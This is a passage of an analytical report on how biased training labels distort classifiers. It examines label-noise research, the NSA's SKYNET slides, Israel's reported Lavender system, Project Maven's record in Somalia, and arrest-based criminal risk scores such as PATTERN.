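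Classifiers can often tolerate random noise without correction, which may make developers overconfident. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, showed that with ten classes, the best possible classifier withstands errors spread evenly over the wrong classes until about 90 per cent of the labels are wrong. The limit falls to 50 per cent if the errors in each class all go to one particular wrong class. They also trained a small neural network on artificial data and concentrated the errors on the clearest cases, those farthest from the boundary between classes. Accuracy fell significantly when only 10 or 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. A default rule can have a similar effect because it gives the same wrong label to a whole group that the model can recognise.

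Software that looks for labelling errors could make this record worse. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) describes a common approach, which is to train a model, flag the labels to which the model assigns a low probability, and delete those examples. In the invented example, the trained model gives every man a score of at least 92 per cent, so the labels flagged as least likely are those of the 30 cleared men. The software would therefore delete the only civilian men whom the army had labelled correctly. Finding the 270 wrong labels would require an audit against outside records.

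Researchers have proposed corrections for labels that are biased, not just noisy, but each requires an assumption about the bias. Jiang and Nachum give some training examples more weight than others in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019). In the simplest version of the army's record, this would mean counting each cleared man as ten people and each man recorded as a militant as about 0.6. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on biased labels with suitable weights is equivalent to training on true labels, if the bias has the mathematical form they assume.

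In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) instead model the process that produced the labels. In one example, the label is a diagnosis of diabetes, not the disease itself. They assume that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them, and they adjust the predictions accordingly. When nobody knows the error rates well, they recommend repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values. For the army's record, that would mean reporting a range of 100 to 550 fighters among the men, which would at least show how little the record establishes.

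### When an additional feature makes predictions worse

A model trained on a proxy label can fail to ignore useless features, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often give a model every feature they have because they expect it to ignore the useless ones. The paper compares a simple model, which predicts the proxy Y' from features X, with a complex model that also uses an additional feature Z. Both models are ideal, meaning that each predicts the average Y' among cases with the same values of the features it uses.

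Their theorem concerns mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the outcomes. When the outcome is the construct Y, the error changes as follows:

error of complex model − error of simple model = V − 2C

V, the improvement in predicting the proxy Y', is E[Var(Y'|X)] − E[Var(Y'|X,Z)], the variation in Y' that Z explains among cases with the same X. It is never negative, so an ideal model never gets worse at predicting the proxy when it gains a feature. C is the average covariance between the complex model's prediction and the construct Y among cases with the same X. It is positive if the complex model tends to give higher scores to those cases where Y is higher.

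The additional feature therefore improves prediction of the proxy and worsens prediction of the construct whenever V is positive and greater than 2C. It separates cases that the simple model scored alike. Some of that separation may match the truth, but if too much of it reflects only the institution's rule, the predictions move further from the truth.

In the example of the thousand deaths, suppose the developer first trains a model on the army's labels using only conduct. The model gives people seen fighting a 99.1 per cent chance of being labelled militants. The army recorded 323 of the other 650 people as militants, so the model gives each of them a 49.7 per cent chance and calls them civilians because this is just under half. Its classifications are therefore 89 per cent accurate when compared with the truth.

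The developer then adds age and sex. The score of the men not seen fighting rises to 92.3 per cent, and the score of the women and children falls to zero. Accuracy on the army's labels rises from 67.4 to 97 per cent, while accuracy on the truth falls from 89 to 70 per cent. The size of that fall depends on the earlier score of 49.7 per cent happening to lie just below the cut-off. The theorem uses mean squared error, which does not depend on a cut-off. V is about 0.138 and C about 0.034, so the mean squared error on the truth rises by about 0.07, from 0.19 to 0.26.

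C is positive in this example because men were more likely than women and children to be fighters. Adding age and sex still does harm, because the army's rule greatly exaggerates how much they reveal about who was a fighter.

A developer can sometimes tell that a feature will do harm without calculating V and C. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show this for a single additional feature when the complex model's prediction is linear in that feature. Their test compares the feature's average covariance with the proxy and with the construct among cases with the same X. If the two covariances have opposite signs, or if the covariance with the construct is zero, leaving the feature out gives better predictions of the construct.

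Their main illustration compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. They assume that the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, but that more police means more arrests for the same behaviour. The person in the heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences for the same record, and so is probably less likely to offend again. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there. A model trained to predict arrests will raise this person's score because of the neighbourhood, when the neighbourhood ought to lower it.

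In a 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues work through the algebra for a simplified model where every variable has a variance of 1. If policing affects arrests, behaviour affects arrests, and past behaviour is related to future behaviour, each with a strength of 0.4, then the covariance between policing and future offending among people with the same arrest record is −0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or −0.064. The covariance between policing and future arrests is about +0.31. These figures assume that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. If that effect is strong enough, the first covariance becomes positive and the feature can help.

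A developer can calculate a feature's covariance with arrests from the data, but not its covariance with offending, because nobody has a full record of offences. The decision to leave out a feature therefore depends on a theory of how the labels were produced, as it does in the paper's application of the theorem to arrests in a large US county.

For medical care, they could check the result against a better measure. They used data on patients' costs and health that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in synthetic form to protect privacy. A complex model predicted future costs from 150 features, including past costs, race, sex and age. A simple model used only the 128 features that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the simple model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

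More features do help if the proxy differs from the construct only by independent additive error, so that Y' = Y + S, with S unrelated to any of the features. The average of Y' for any group of similar cases is then the average of Y plus a constant, so whatever improves the prediction of one also improves the prediction of the other. A height read from a ruler fits this description well, but a yes-or-no label seldom does, because the chance of wrongly labeling someone a militant depends on how many civilians are in a group, and that varies with the features.

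Leaving out a feature may not be enough if the remaining features reveal it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, then created biased scores by raising men's and lowering women's by a random amount whose average they varied from 0 to 2.5 points. They trained models on the biased scores using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a document's content, and left out explicit information about gender.

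The models learned the bias anyway. The embeddings revealed applicants' gender almost perfectly, and when the researchers changed the signs of gender in an application, about 91 per cent of the added gap between men and women passed through to the model's scores. At the largest bias, the top fifth of applicants included almost no women. Removing names, pronouns and other cues before making the embeddings did not solve the problem, because a model could still identify gender fairly well from the remaining text.

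The researchers then replaced the embeddings with 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. As the theorem would suggest, models with only these features predicted the original scores better than models with richer inputs did, and the biased scores worse. This remedy works only if experts can list what matters. Some bias can also remain, because a model can still give too little weight to a relevant activity that is more common among women.

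### When a biased label does little harm

In the invented example, the army's labels give badly wrong probabilities but the correct order. Men seen fighting rank first, then other men, then women and children, whether the ranking is based on the army's record or the truth. Investigators who could examine only the 350 highest-scoring cases would choose the same 350 men either way. A developer could recover the 89 per cent accurate model by calling people militants only if their score is above 95 per cent, but would find no reason in the record to choose that cut-off.

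Menon and colleagues worked out conditions under which wrong labels preserve the ranking. Roughly, errors must become rarer as cases become clearer, and the balance between the two kinds of error must not shift in a way that overturns the order. These conditions reasonably describe a tired annotator who mostly makes mistakes on hard examples.

They also showed that label errors don't change the best yes-or-no decision if, for each kind of case, the errors are equally likely in both directions and affect fewer than half of the labels. In one experiment, they removed the ambiguous digits from a set of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipped labels more often near the boundary between the two, and trained models to tell them apart. With about 30 per cent of the training labels wrong, a simple linear model classified 94 per cent of the test digits correctly. With 45 per cent wrong, its accuracy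 fell to 69 per cent.

This protection applies only to a cut-off of one half. Suppose an institution acts only when it is at least 90 per cent sure, and one in five positive cases and one in five negative cases are mislabelled. A case with a true probability of 90 per cent will then score only 74 per cent. To use the right cut-off, the institution has to know the error rate for that kind of case.

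A model's rankings can also be wrong when evidence is easier to find in some places than in others. Suppose, in a variation on the invented example, that investigators clear 60 per cent of civilian men in the towns but can't reach the villages, and that a man's conduct is equally informative in both. Among townsmen seen fighting, 91.4 per cent are fighters, and the army records 94.9 per cent as militants. Among village men not seen fighting, only 22.9 per cent are fighters, but the army records all of them as militants because investigators have cleared none. A model trained on that record would rank a villager who was probably a civilian as more likely to be a militant than a townsman who was very probably a fighter.

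## How targeting systems choose their training examples

Unlike the army in the invented example, which had a label for everyone in its record, a military that wants to find living militants usually has only a short list of people it already believes are militants and knows little about a far larger population. The people on the list can serve as positive examples, meaning cases that belong to the category. Developers still have to decide who else belongs on the list, whom to treat as negative examples, and how to check the model's answers.

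Some information is public about how three targeting systems chose their training examples. Leaked slides describe SKYNET, an American project that analysed phone records in Pakistan. Anonymous officers have described Lavender, an Israeli system for Gaza, though the Israeli military disputes their account. Journalists have reconstructed part of the history of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video and other data.

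### SKYNET's seven couriers

The US National Security Agency's *SKYNET* (2012) is a set of slides describing its analysts' search for al-Qaeda couriers. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the slides, and The Intercept published them in May 2015. The analysts started with "a handful of courier selectors". A selector is an identifier such as a phone number or a SIM card's identity number. From about 55 million selectors that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan, the analysts wanted to find others that behaved similarly.

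The data was phone metadata, which records when, where and with whom someone used a phone, but not what anyone said. It yielded 80 features covering phone use and travel. Couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell sites than typical Pakistani phones, a sign that their owners travelled more.

The positive examples were seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities. The analysts did not explain in the slides how the agency knew these belonged to couriers. For negative examples, they drew selectors at random, following the instruction "Assume that random draws of Pakistani selectors are nontargets".

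To test a model, the analysts trained it on six of the seven couriers and 100,000 random selectors, then checked how highly it scored the seventh courier. They repeated this, leaving out each courier in turn, a method called leave-one-out testing. They reported the false alarm rate, the share of random selectors the model wrongly flags, at a cut-off where it misses half of the couriers.

The simplest model averaged the known couriers' features and scored every other selector by its closeness to that average. At a 50 per cent miss rate, it flagged 20 per cent of the random selectors, or 43 per cent when it used only features of outgoing activity. Guessing would have flagged 50 per cent. The next model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Its false alarm rate was 0.18 per cent.

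The analysts also looked for more positive examples. They searched an office's intelligence reports for the word "courier", removed numbers that weren't mobile phones, and kept selectors with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data cut the false alarm rate to 0.008 per cent.

These extra labels are much weaker than the original seven. A phone number in a report about couriers could belong to a courier's cousin or to someone he called once. The analysts also chose the extra numbers partly for how their owners travelled, then trained a model that used travel to recognise couriers. The model would learn to associate that kind of travel with couriers, whether or not the new examples were couriers. The extra data made the results slightly worse on another of the agency's measures, which reflects how high the hidden couriers ranked.

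### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Nobody had checked whether any of SKYNET's 100,000 random selectors were couriers' phones, so they were unlabelled rather than negative examples. Researchers call this problem positive-unlabelled learning, and it is common wherever an institution records the cases it finds but not the cases it has ruled out.

A model can still learn something useful if the known positives are typical of all positives. Suppose the agency knows a share c of all couriers, and that share is the same for every kind of courier. Then for a phone with features x:

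P(Y'|x) = c × P(Y|x)

Here Y' means that the agency has the phone on its list, and Y means that the phone really belongs to a courier. If the agency knows one courier in 50, c is 0.02, and a phone with a 50 per cent chance of belonging to a courier gets a score of only 1 per cent. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking is still correct, and anyone who knows c can divide by it to recover the true probabilities. The NSA drew its couriers and its random selectors separately, which changes the scores but not the ranking.

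Assuming that randomly drawn selectors did not belong to couriers probably did little harm here. If 1,000 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, a random draw of 100,000 would contain about two of them. The same assumption would do more harm for a common category, because many of the supposed negatives would be positives.

The assumption that the known couriers are typical is much harder to defend. An agency may find couriers because they phone a house already under surveillance, for example, and never learn of more careful ones. In that case c varies with the features, and the model learns to find the kind of courier the agency already catches. Seven examples are too few to show how far this had happened. The seven may also have belonged to the same network and shared routes or habits. If so, a model trained on six of them would find the seventh more easily than a courier from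 outside the network.

### The base-rate problem

At a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, the model would wrongly flag 99,000 of the 55 million selectors, and at the lower rate of 0.008 per cent it would wrongly flag 4,400. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) gave nearly the first figure as a number of people, but it is a number of selectors, and one person may have several.

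The number of flagged phones that would belong to couriers depends on how common couriers are in the population (the base rate). Nobody has published that rate, so the table uses two guesses. In both cases the model finds half of the couriers.

| False alarm rate | Selectors wrongly flagged | Share of flagged selectors that are couriers', if 1,000 exist | Share if 100 exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | about 99,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
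| 0.008% | about 4,400 | 10.2% | 1.1% |

Even under the more favourable assumptions, about nine in ten flagged phones would belong to someone else. That many mistakes might be acceptable in a list of numbers to investigate further, but would be indefensible in a list of people to attack.

The rates are also uncertain. On a test set of 100,000 selectors, 0.008 per cent is eight phones. Even if the seven couriers were a random sample of all couriers, a cut-off at the middle one could miss from about 18 to 82 per cent of all couriers (95 per cent interval).

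Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the method in an Ars Technica article by Grothoff and Porup (2016), *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. He said there were very few "known terrorists" with which to train and test a model. He added, in remarks that Popular Science reprinted, that the NSA's assessment of the model was worthless if it had used the same records for training and testing. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, he called the methods "ridiculously optimistic".

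The objection about reusing records does not apply to the seven couriers, since the analysts held each one out in turn. It may well apply to the random selectors, because it is unclear from the slides whether the 100,000 used in the test were the same 100,000 used in training. If they were, the model would rarely raise a false alarm on them, since a random forest can come close to memorising its training examples, and these phones were labelled as innocent.

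### Agreement with earlier suspicion

The analysts also ran the models on all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the highest scorers were already "tasked", meaning the agency had chosen them for surveillance. With the extra training data, 21 of the top 500 and 6 of the top 100 were tasked. The analysts wrote that this led them to believe they were "on the right track".

The reported baseline was 0.64 tasked selectors in a random 500, so the model did much better than chance at finding phones the agency was interested in. But that baseline is about one selector in 780. If it holds across all 55 million, the agency had tasked some 70,000 selectors, and it is hard to believe that so many belonged to couriers. The test therefore measured agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, whatever their grounds. The other 479 selectors aren't necessarily mistakes, because the purpose was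 to find unknown couriers.

One of the high scorers was probably the phone of Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, his scored highest. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan denied belonging to either group. The model could not have produced those descriptions from phone metadata, so they must have come from elsewhere in the agency's files. The model only gave a high score to someone who moved around like a courier, which a reporter who travels to interview militants could easily do.

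Grothoff and Porup connected SKYNET with drone strikes, citing a former director of the NSA and the CIA who said "we kill people based on metadata". The slides don't mention strikes. They describe preliminary results and end by noting how much work remained. American strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010, two years before the date on the slides, so SKYNET can't account for most of the deaths there. A courier may also be more useful alive, since he may lead his pursuers to somebody more important. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* noted that Martin Robbins of the Guardian had disputed both The Intercept's and Ars Technica's accounts. The agency could still have used a later version to choose targets, but the slides are not evidence that it did.

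### Lavender and the meaning of "Hamas operative"

The evidence on Lavender is nearly the opposite, with much about its use in strikes and very little about the model. In April 2024, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. The investigation appeared in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which shared the testimony with the Guardian before publication.

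According to these sources, developers gave Lavender information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned to recognise their characteristics. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recommends features for such a system, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. The book does not name Lavender. If Lavender used such features, the war would have made them less reliable, because displaced people change addresses and, as one source said, Palestinians in wartime "change phones all the time".

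Some of the positive examples used to train Lavender were not fighters. A source who had worked with the data science team said that its members used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who do jobs such as firefighting and rescue, and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so "operative" could cover people whose only connection was a government job. The source warned that training on these people's communications would make Lavender more likely to pick out civilians when it was applied to the whole population. This is because a classifier learns P(Y'|X), so if the list of operatives includes rescue workers, communicating like a rescue worker becomes evidence of being an operative.

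None of the sources explained what the developers used as negative examples. If they treated everyone else in Gaza as a negative, the labels would have been less accurate than SKYNET's. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives pre-war estimates that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members. That is more than 1 per cent of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and a far larger share of its adult men.

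The category could also widen after training. An officer called B. said the system produced 37,000 potential targets at its peak, but the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When officers defined the term more broadly, he said, the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He also said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower ratings.

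Lowering the cut-off and widening the training label are different changes, although B.'s account does not fully separate them. Lowering the cut-off accepts weaker evidence but leaves each person's rating unchanged, while widening the label changes the ratings themselves. With a wider label, a police officer may score highly because the model has correctly learned that the label includes police officers. Raising the cut-off again would reverse the first change but not the second.

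### Who judged the 90 per cent

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. The staff found Lavender 90 per cent accurate, and the army then approved its widespread use. The Guardian attributes the check to Unit 8200, which also developed the system.

This test is better than SKYNET's in one respect, because people looked at individual cases. The sample was also large enough, since with 300 cases the margin of error on a figure of 90 per cent would be about three and a half points.

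The reported 90 per cent accuracy depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes it as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere he takes the remaining 10 per cent to be people outside its military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training team, they would have counted police officers as correct. If, for example, a fifth of the people they counted as correct were police officers or civil defence workers, only 72 per cent of the sample would have belonged to the military wing, but the reported accuracy would still have been 90 per cent.

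The figure also doesn't count militants whom Lavender missed, and it applies only to the cut-off in force when the staff drew the sample. The error rate would probably be higher among people added later at a lower cut-off.

According to the sources, officers did little to catch those mistakes. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. That check would expose an error if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to his son or brother, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were like the latter. Like the American counting rule reported in 2012, the check did almost nothing to distinguish civilian men from militants.

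### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. In a statement to the Guardian, they denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. IDF (2024), an official explanation updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Under the military's rules, an analyst must identify each target independently, an authorised officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike. The rules define a targetable person as a member of an organised armed group or someone taking a direct part in hostilities.

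The two accounts are partly about different things, since the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a target would have broken the rules as the IDF states them.

The accounts conflict directly over whether the military predicts who is a militant. The IDF's denial is hard to square with a 2023 lecture, obtained by +972 Magazine, by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants, and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. The lecture doesn't prove that Lavender works this way, because he did not name it, but it does show that the unit had built a system of this kind.

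The IDF says that its tools rely on sources that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized", so even on its own account the tools start from people's categories. A legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point makes the general point that if categories are too broad or ambiguous, the outputs will be systematically flawed. An analyst who reviews those outputs using the same categories would find little wrong with them.

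### Project Maven: detecting people and vehicles

Project Maven began with simpler labels. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, recounts how the Pentagon and its contractors trained models on huge quantities of images and drone video to detect objects in new footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it.

To train an object detector, annotators usually draw a box around each object in an image and name it, for example "person" or "vehicle". The boxes are the positive examples, and everything outside them is negative by default. Developers then measure how well the model's boxes match the annotators' boxes on new images. Labelling objects is much less contestable than labelling militants, because two people looking at a clear picture will normally agree whether it contains a truck. But if an annotator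 overlooks a child, as the analysts did at El Buur, the default makes the child part of the background that the model learns to ignore.

The early models did even this task poorly. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reported that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent.

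A correct detection can still contribute to a disputed killing. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. During the raid, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

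Maven had succeeded as an object detector, because there was a vehicle. The judgement that its occupants were a threat was separate, and a mistake in it would not affect any measure of detection accuracy. Something similar may have happened in a set of US air strikes. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped to identify their targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student.

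Software can also judge who is a militant. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars and AI Now Institute, is a fictional story based on technology that, according to the story's makers, advanced militaries use. In it, a vision system labels figures as "military-aged males" from their size and gait, and another program rates how likely a man is to belong to the enemy army. There is no public evidence that Maven's vision models used the "military-aged male" label. But Maven now does much more than analyse images. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and it supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Any model that proposes targets needs some definition of a target, and the Pentagon has not published the one it uses.

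### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

According to Manson, developers trained Maven's first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia before the system arrived at a US base there in December 2017. In a November 2026 investigation, Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures.

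| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

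At about the same time, in 2017, Trump loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Each of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the number of civilians killed per strike. Maven could also have contributed, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks.

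Separating these causes would require knowing which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon keeps that secret. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, therefore claims less than its headline might suggest. Shabibi found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't establish that Maven made things worse. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

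### When the dead become training examples

A targeting system could affect its own future labels. Suppose a model flags a group of men with the same features, only 20 per cent of whom are fighters. Strikes kill 50 of them, 10 fighters and 40 civilians. The army counts unidentified men as militants by default and later clears four of the civilians, so it records 46 of the 50 dead as militants.

If developers then add these deaths to the training data, a model trained on them will give men with those features a score of 92 per cent, although the true figure is still 20. More men like them will pass the cut-off, and if the army strikes them and counts the dead in the same way, the new records will appear to confirm the score. Nobody would learn much about fighters the model had rated as harmless, because the army would have no reason to strike them and so would record no deaths among them.

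No public document shows that SKYNET, Lavender or Maven was retrained on records of people killed in strikes. This report infers the possibility from two well-documented practices: armies have recorded civilians as militants after killing them, and developers often retrain models on new data. A military could avoid this feedback loop by training only on people whose membership in an armed group it had established before any strike, using other evidence such as captured documents.

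SKYNET comes closest, because the NSA fed its own suspicions back into the model. The agency searched its own reports for new couriers and checked the results against the people it was already watching. But the slides do not mention deaths. The IDF says it regularly updates Lavender, but not whether the updates include casualty assessments. No published report connects the Israeli database of named fighters with Lavender's training.

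The first half of the loop occurred at El Buur, where AFRICOM initially counted a young mother as a militant. Any developer who had trained a model on that count before the correction would have included her as an example of a militant.

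## Arrest as the training label for crime

American courts and prisons use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to fail in some specified way after release, and they publish a good deal about these scores. More than 60 per cent of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses such tools to inform judges' decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Most of the tools learn from arrests, because nobody has a full record of crimes.

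### How a score is built

Developers start with people released in the past. They record what each person's file contained at release and whether the person later failed, then fit a model that predicts failure from the file. Many tools convert the result into points that staff can add up, and use cut-offs to sort the totals into categories.

The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool of this kind called PATTERN, which Congress required in the First Step Act of 2018. It draws on 15 items, including age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. Men and women each have their own two scales, one for general recidivism and one for violence. On the men's general scale, totals run from −22 to 109, and 55 or more is "high risk". The category affects how long people stay in prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they spend in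 approved programmes, or 15 days if they stay in the minimum or low category on both scales.

PATTERN's developers defined failure on the general scale as any return to federal custody or any arrest within three years. Arrests for traffic offences don't count, except for drunk driving. Someone returned to custody for a technical violation, such as breaking a condition of supervision, therefore counts as a recidivist without having committed a new crime. On the violence scale, only an arrest for a violent offence counts. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019 and reported the share who failed under each definition.

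| Group and definition of failure | Within one year | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any arrest or return to custody | 28.5% | 39.8% | 46.8% |
| Men, arrest for violence | 7.8% | 14.0% | 18.9% |
| Women, any arrest or return to custody | 17.4% | 25.5% | 31.4% |
| Women, arrest for violence | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5.5% |

The same 35,136 men include about 2,700 failures under the narrowest of these definitions and 16,400 under the broadest.

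The words "high risk" also cover very different probabilities. Of the men in the high category on the general scale, 77.5 per cent failed within three years. On the violence scale the figure was 38.7 per cent for men and 21.4 per cent for women, so nearly four in five women in that category had no arrest for violence.

Prisoners count as higher risk overall if they are in the medium or high category on either scale. For 4,042 men, or 11.5 per cent, this was true of only one scale, so a rule that required both would have put them in the lower-risk group. In April 2022 the attorney general moved the cut-offs on the general scales, so a prisoner near a cut-off could change category without doing anything. The National Institute of Justice says the change reduced the tool's racial impact.

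Tools for defendants awaiting trial also predict missed court dates. *Triage Score* (2026) gives the definitions used in a Utah study of one such tool, the PSA. A defendant "failed to appear" if the court issued a bench warrant after a missed hearing, so someone who missed a hearing would count as having appeared if a lenient judge set a new date instead of issuing a warrant. "New criminal activity" meant an arrest or citation for an offence punishable by incarceration.

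### Defendants with no outcome

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime. Developers therefore have outcomes only for the defendants judges released, which is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but 40 make threats in the courtroom and the judge detains them. Police later arrest 6 of the 60 she releases. A model trained only on the records and arrests of released defendants will give all 100 a 10 per cent risk. If police would have arrested 20 of the other 40 had she released them, the correct figure for the whole group is 26 per cent. A held-out test would not expose the error, because it too would contain only released defendants.

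Developers can estimate the missing labels, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method for doing so depends on assumptions nobody can verify. The obvious assumption, that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, is false in the example above.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting rare violence, offers a partial reply. A judge needs to know how likely a defendant is to commit violence if released, and outcomes among released defendants are evidence of that. This argument is persuasive for defendants who resemble the people judges already release, but the paper concedes that applying a tool more widely takes further assumptions. It also presents a dilemma for the tools' supporters. If detained defendants are far more dangerous than released ones, judges are already identifying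 them without the tool. And if the tool can't beat judges on released defendants, whose outcomes anyone can check, there is little reason to trust it on detained ones.

Utah's procedures make the problem easier to handle. Judges there make the first release decision from paper files, without a live hearing, and *Triage Score* used the same files. It could therefore compare detained and released defendants whose files looked alike, without the risk that a judge had reacted to something in the courtroom. This would not work for any kind of file that led judges to detain everyone, because there would be no released defendants to compare.

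PATTERN largely avoids the selective labels problem because most federal prisoners are eventually released. But the accuracy of its labels, as with pretrial tools, still depends on how well arrests indicate crimes.

### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers regard arrests for violence as the least biased arrest data. Police have less discretion over serious violence than over minor offences, and the racial make-up of the people they arrest for it roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this using crimes that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They calculated the share of incidents that led to an arrest among the roughly 3.5 million with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

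| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |

Geography explains much of the lower arrest rate for Black offenders. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the corresponding figures were 54 and 57 per cent. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide figure for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

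Someone who commits one reported assault in Nashville is more likely to be labelled a recidivist than someone who commits two in Memphis, who has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one arrest if the two cases are independent. A score trained on arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending among people like those in Memphis, most of whom are Black. It would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because police make an arrest in only about a quarter of the rapes they know about.

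Fogliato and colleagues next used regression to control for the circumstances of each crime, such as weapons, injuries and the police agency involved. White offenders still had higher odds of arrest, by about 27 per cent for robbery but only 3 or 4 per cent for assault. Rape and murder showed no statistically significant difference. But the estimates for race changed when the researchers gave more weight to different kinds of incident, and the sign reversed for simple assaults with Black victims. They concluded that such a model cannot isolate an effect of race, and that earlier studies that reported a single figure had relied on similar models.

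Arrest rates are low in places where more of the offenders are Black, possibly because police put less effort into crimes against Black victims or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The data cannot separate these explanations. Most violent crime is between people of the same race, so if the first explanation is right, the lower arrest rate for Black offenders is a result of discrimination against Black victims.

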